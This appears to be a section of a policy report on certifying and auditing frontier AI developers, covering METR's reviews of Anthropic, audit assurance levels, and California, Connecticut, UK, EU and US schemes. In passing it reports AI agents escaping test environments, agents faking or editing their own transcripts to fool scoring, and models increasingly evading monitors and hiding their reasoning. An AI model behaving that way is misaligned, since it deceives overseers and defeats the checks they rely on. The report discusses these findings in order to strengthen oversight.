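Smaller incidents like these are common enough to count, and they could provide an earlier test of a certifier. If certified developers' models escaped their test environments as often as other developers' models, the certificate would deserve little trust. But a low number of escapes would not show that the risk of a catastrophe was low, because nobody knows how closely the two are related.

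### What reviewers found in Anthropic's reports

Without claims data, a certificate has to rest on experts' judgement of the evidence. METR has made such judgements for Anthropic several times, and its reviews are the closest thing to a trial run of certification.

In October 2026, METR published its view of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of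 the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A certificate summing up this review as "low risk, independently confirmed" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the reviewers' main concern, that the conclusion may not hold for more capable models. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

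An earlier review by METR (2026) followed a similar pattern. METR examined Anthropic's claim in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic based the claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research.

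METR had much better access for its next assessment, published in November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

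Such secrecy is an argument for certification, since a certificate lets outsiders benefit from evidence they cannot see. SOC 2 reports serve the same purpose, and the Delve allegations show what can go wrong when few people can compare them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement. She writes that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even good scores are hard to interpret, because a developer's training may have taught the model only to do well on the tests.

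### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Much of the evidence about unsupervised behaviour comes from a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. If an agent writes that it plans to cheat, a person or another AI system can stop it. An assessor can also read the text afterwards to find out why something went wrong.

This evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of advanced models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to escape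 from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

The agents in the Hugging Face case also interfered with their own records. They wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to edit or fake them. Wijk and colleagues found small instances of successful faking in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Just as a financial auditor who suspects false invoices can check with the bank, an assessor of AI agents would need logs that the agents cannot reach, and would have to test whether the agents can reach them.

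An assessment method that works on this year's model may fail on next year's. After each update, the certifier would need to repeat the tests and also show that they still work.

### The case for certifying something now

Supporters of certification can point out that this market is tiny compared with the others. Cyber Essentials has to persuade more than a million businesses, while only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside those companies. If ten companies were eligible, those four would make up 40%. A developer's absence would also be easy to notice, unlike most missing website seals.

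Outside evaluators already do much of the testing that a certificate would need. AISI tests models before release, and the Hugging Face investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They obtained more than a thousand very long transcripts but had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR avoided the usual issuer-pays problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, though it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000.

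METR still depends on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. These are serious objections to METR as a regulator, but they are less damaging to its reviews so far, since METR published sharp criticism of Anthropic's evidence while Anthropic still had the right to veto it.

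Certifiers could also begin with narrower claims than that a model will never act against its developer's wishes, which nobody can yet certify. An assessor can find out who is able to copy the model's weights, whether the developer records every copy, and whether a hired team of hackers can steal one. An assessor can also test whether an agent can reach the internet from inside a test environment. The 2026 incidents suggest that developers and testers are often wrong about this. Security auditors have most of the necessary skills, and they can publish a pass or a failure without revealing how the model works.

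A certificate could also make the narrow claim that a developer follows its own published safety policy. An assessor could check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, finished them before release and acted on the results. The FTC used the same approach against TRUSTe when it compared the number of promised annual reviews with the number carried out.

The weakness of a certificate of adherence is that the company writes the policy and can change it. One of Nathan Calvin's criticisms was that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risks. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic's August report also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company could keep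 its certificate through any number of such changes, so the certificate should name the version of the policy and list what has changed since the last assessment.

Some promises are difficult to check even with good access. METR saw extensive private data but could say only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Before an assessor could certify that a developer respects such a threshold, the developer would have to define it precisely enough that two competent assessors would usually agree on whether a model had crossed it.

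## Proposals to put law, access or money behind voluntary AI assurance, 2025 to 2026

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decided what METR could see. In 2025 and 2026 researchers and governments proposed ways to make such assessments depend less on a developer's goodwill. Some proposals would give assessors more access, and others would reward developers that agree to an assessment or put pressure on those that refuse.

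### Frontier AI auditing

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Under the proposal, private auditors would use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. They would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

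An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so it would have included the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each step up, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

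| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off, and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything the company hides; abilities that are hard to draw out |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, safety documents and past incidents; interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
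| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a reader who assumes the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

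They recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible. Their most optimistic dates for reaching these levels were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, and both depended on large investments starting soon.

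One AAL-2 audit a year for each of ten developers would cost roughly $10 million in total, which is little for companies of their size. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that money is a smaller obstacle than finding skilled auditors and getting access to company secrets.

At the lower levels, a developer could pay its own auditor as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this solves the issuer-pays problem. They want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

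They also want auditors to avoid relying on one client. Rules in other fields often cap a single client's share of a firm's yearly fees at 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may be only about ten such developers.

Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed significantly, the certification would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor had reviewed the change. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company.

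A new oversight body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as in the Gujarat experiment.

Developers would gain mainly through sales, investment and insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for uses such as health care and defence. They concede that this would miss developers that do not sell to governments, including a few, such as Safe Superintelligence, that do not focus on selling products at all. So they also discuss compulsory audits, but do not recommend a particular law.

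Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC. They know the practical problems well but also have an interest in creating demand for audits.

### California's SB 813

Other proposals build on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition should then favour regulators that find cheaper ways to reach the target, while the government could withdraw the licence of any that missed it.

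American state legislators kept the idea of approved private assessors but dropped the duty to hire one, so they needed to give developers another reason to use them. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 initially offered protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer could then have used a certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

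The committee's analysis criticised this idea because immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the cost. Each certifier would also have audited its own independence from the AI industry. The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill, although they usually represent opposite sides in such lawsuits.

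Legislators then weakened the protection in stages. If an AI system that controlled a home's heating started a fire and the family sued the developer, a certificate would normally have defeated the claim under the first version. A later version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the family proved otherwise. The January 2026 version dropped that presumption.

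Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026, after the Assembly had passed it by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The family in the example could therefore still win, although the audit might help the developer's defence.

The law creates a category of state-approved assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how assessors qualify and how they lose their status. A developer may pay an IVO market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. An IVO has no legal right to see the developer's systems or records, so it must negotiate access, as METR does now. A developer that refuses an audit can still sell its products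 in California.

GovBuddy's summary still describes a state AI safety commission that legislators removed from the bill in August. Anyone relying on it would think California had created a much stronger institution.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together, the two laws do more to organise the supply of assessors than to increase developers' demand for them.

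### The Connecticut pilot

Connecticut offers a more definite legal benefit. Governor Ned Lamont signed the first version of its IVO pilot as part of SB 5, a wider AI law. Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026) dates the signing to 2 June 2026, but Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) gives 27 May. A second law soon replaced the pilot's rules with very similar ones, according to an official Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026).

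Under the current rules, in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify AI models in a pilot program. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the department must run the pilot within its available budget. The rules do not specify who pays the IVOs, but organizations applying to become IVOs must explain how they will avoid conflicts of interest.

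Fathom, which also supported this law, describes a system in which the state sets safety goals and verifiers check whether products meet them. The law's text gives verifiers a bigger role, because each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements and targets it will use. If the department approves different definitions, a developer can choose the verifier with the loosest one. The main protection against a weak standard is therefore the department's judgement when it decides which applications to approve.

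A developer could present the verification as evidence in court only if the state had approved the verifier to assess the kind of risk at issue. The developer would lose this right if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It could not use the verification as evidence in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

The law also lets the state remove a verifier from the pilot if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious fault in the verifier's methods. Verifiers must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a significant change to its training data or intended use.

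A calculation with made-up numbers suggests how much this legal benefit could be worth. Suppose a developer faces ten lawsuits a year for $5 million each, and verification lowers its chance of losing each one from 50% to 45%. The developer would save on average 10 × $5 million × 0.05, or $2.5 million a year, which would more than pay for an AAL-2 audit.

Now suppose the developer also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, but could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt. The same five-point improvement in court saves it just:

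1/10,000 × $10 billion × 0.05 = $50,000 a year

Legal protection can thus make verification worthwhile for everyday accidents while adding almost nothing to a developer's reasons for preventing a catastrophe.

The first version of the pilot was due to begin on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and the pilot closes in March 2031. If the replacement version keeps the same start date, the evaluators will have only 18 months of the pilot to study. They should be able to count the developers that joined, but they probably won't be able to tell whether verified models caused less harm.

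Virginia has taken a smaller step. Its governor signed a law in spring 2026 that tells a state commission to study IVOs.

### Britain starts with the assessors

The British government decided it was too early to certify the assessors. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* estimated that 524 companies were selling AI assurance in Britain. They contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI were reduced. Independent assessors were a relatively small part of the market.

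The roadmap addresses four problems. Customers struggle to judge the quality of an assessor, too few people have the right mix of skills, assessors cannot always get the information they need, and they have few places to develop new methods with AI companies. The first is a lemons problem, like the one Singapore tried to solve by accrediting testers.

The government considered three remedies for poor-quality AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods that assessors use, or having UKAS accredit whole firms. Accreditation would give a firm a mark of credibility, but according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, it needs technical standards, which are still few and narrow in scope. For example, UKAS cannot confirm that a firm tests chatbots competently until there is an agreed standard for a competent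 test.

The UK government preferred to build a profession before certifying methods or accrediting firms (BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation*). Even certificates for individuals would have to wait for good training and careful design, according to ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*. The government promised a consortium to do the preparatory work, a description of the skills assessors need, and a fund for new assurance methods.

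Progress has been slow. The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026)). BCS says the consortium's first-year tasks include a code of ethics and a skills framework. Separately, UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard.

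This approach avoids giving assessors an official mark before anyone can judge them. But it gives developers no new reason to hire an assessor and gives assessors no right to see anything. The roadmap dates from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, so its plans depend on the support of ministers who did not write it.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet these legal duties.

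Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission's AI Office that it meets the act's duties in another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers do most of the assessment themselves and pay for it. The code also requires them to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched and cannot find any. The AI Office receives a report on each model's risks. Signing the code gives a company a clearer route to compliance but does not guarantee that it has complied. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

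Refusals weaken the code less than they weaken the American state laws. A developer that stays out of Connecticut's pilot avoids the assessment altogether, while Meta, which did not sign the code, still has to satisfy the AI Office. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that companies value voluntary assurance, since the alternative was to meet the same duties without an agreed method. The act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face case could fall outside it.

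### America's voluntary framework

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

Events that month cast doubt on whether AI assurance was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

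The argument describes the incentives persuasively. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks probably won't treat a request for early access as optional. But a normal licensing system also has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tests, what counts as a failure or whether it treats all companies alike.

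The thirty-day limit also restricts what the government can find out. It allows time for a short AAL-1 audit but not for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. An official who approved a model after a month would know whether it had obvious dangerous abilities, but would still have to trust the developer on much else.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace this arrangement with written law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. States could keep their own stronger laws.

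| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions |

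The SAFE AI Act would give assessors the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues associate with their higher levels, and developers could not revoke it. Government evaluators would also avoid the issuer-pays problem, though they could still come under political pressure. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

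### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Supporters of binding rules can point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop the industry's best-known voluntary promise. The company had committed to pausing the development of more dangerous models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also argued that some of the strongest protections would require governments or the whole industry to act. It kept a list of measures it would take alone and put more emphasis on publishing risk reports.

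The first reason has some merit, because attackers could turn to another company's model. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and the promise was most valuable as a guarantee for when keeping it would be expensive. Customers or officials who had relied on it could not enforce it.

Other companies have cut back voluntary safety work. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team, Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society division and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work.

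Under these proposals, a frontier AI auditor could have told the public that Anthropic had weakened its policy, and might have reviewed the company's certification. A Connecticut verifier could have suspended its approval only if the change affected a verified model. None of the voluntary schemes could have made the company pause, but a regulator with the power to block a release could have kept a limit in place after Anthropic changed its policy.

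### Whether voluntary schemes prepare for law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary assurance argue that it can build skills and standards faster than a legislature can write rules. James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's pilot, said that AI changes faster than governments can regulate it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that regulation tends to come after much of the damage is done, as it did with social media, and that companies may do no more than the law requires.

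Critics reply that if a government approves assessors before anyone can measure their quality, it will endorse bad ones. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register of AI auditors without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents companies that might have to be audited, so it may dislike strict standards too. But her warning fits the Delve allegations, which involved licensed auditors.

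Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern. They warn that companies may shop for favourable opinions if standards are too loose, and that audits may become box-ticking if standards are too rigid. They propose inspecting the auditors and publishing how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They also warn that a broad legal shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Critics have already improved both laws. California removed its shield before passing SB 813, and Connecticut made its legal benefit much narrower.

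The other objection is that a voluntary scheme gives politicians an excuse to wait. American privacy seals are the clearest precedent. The FTC gave them more time in 1999. A year later it asked Congress for a privacy law, and Congress did not pass one. Nobody can show that the seals caused the law to fail, because it might have failed without them.

Supporters answer that the new schemes do not prevent legislation. Connecticut's attorney general can still sue a verified developer, and California's law exempts nobody from other rules. Carrying out any of the three proposals before Congress would also require skilled evaluators, most of whom now learn the job through voluntary assurance work.

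Critics can reply that compulsory assurance would also train evaluators, and more of them. Financial audits, which supporters often compare to AI audits, are mandatory for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Hadfield and Clark's original plan was also mandatory for companies.

A legislature could get some of both by announcing a date on which voluntary assessments become compulsory. Singapore is doing something similar with its security label for routers. Assessors could expect customers, and developers would have a reason to start early. But the date could arrive before reliable methods exist, which would force auditors to certify things they cannot measure. The first requirements would therefore have to cover work that auditors can already do, such as an AAL-1 audit or a test of whether outsiders can steal a model's weights.
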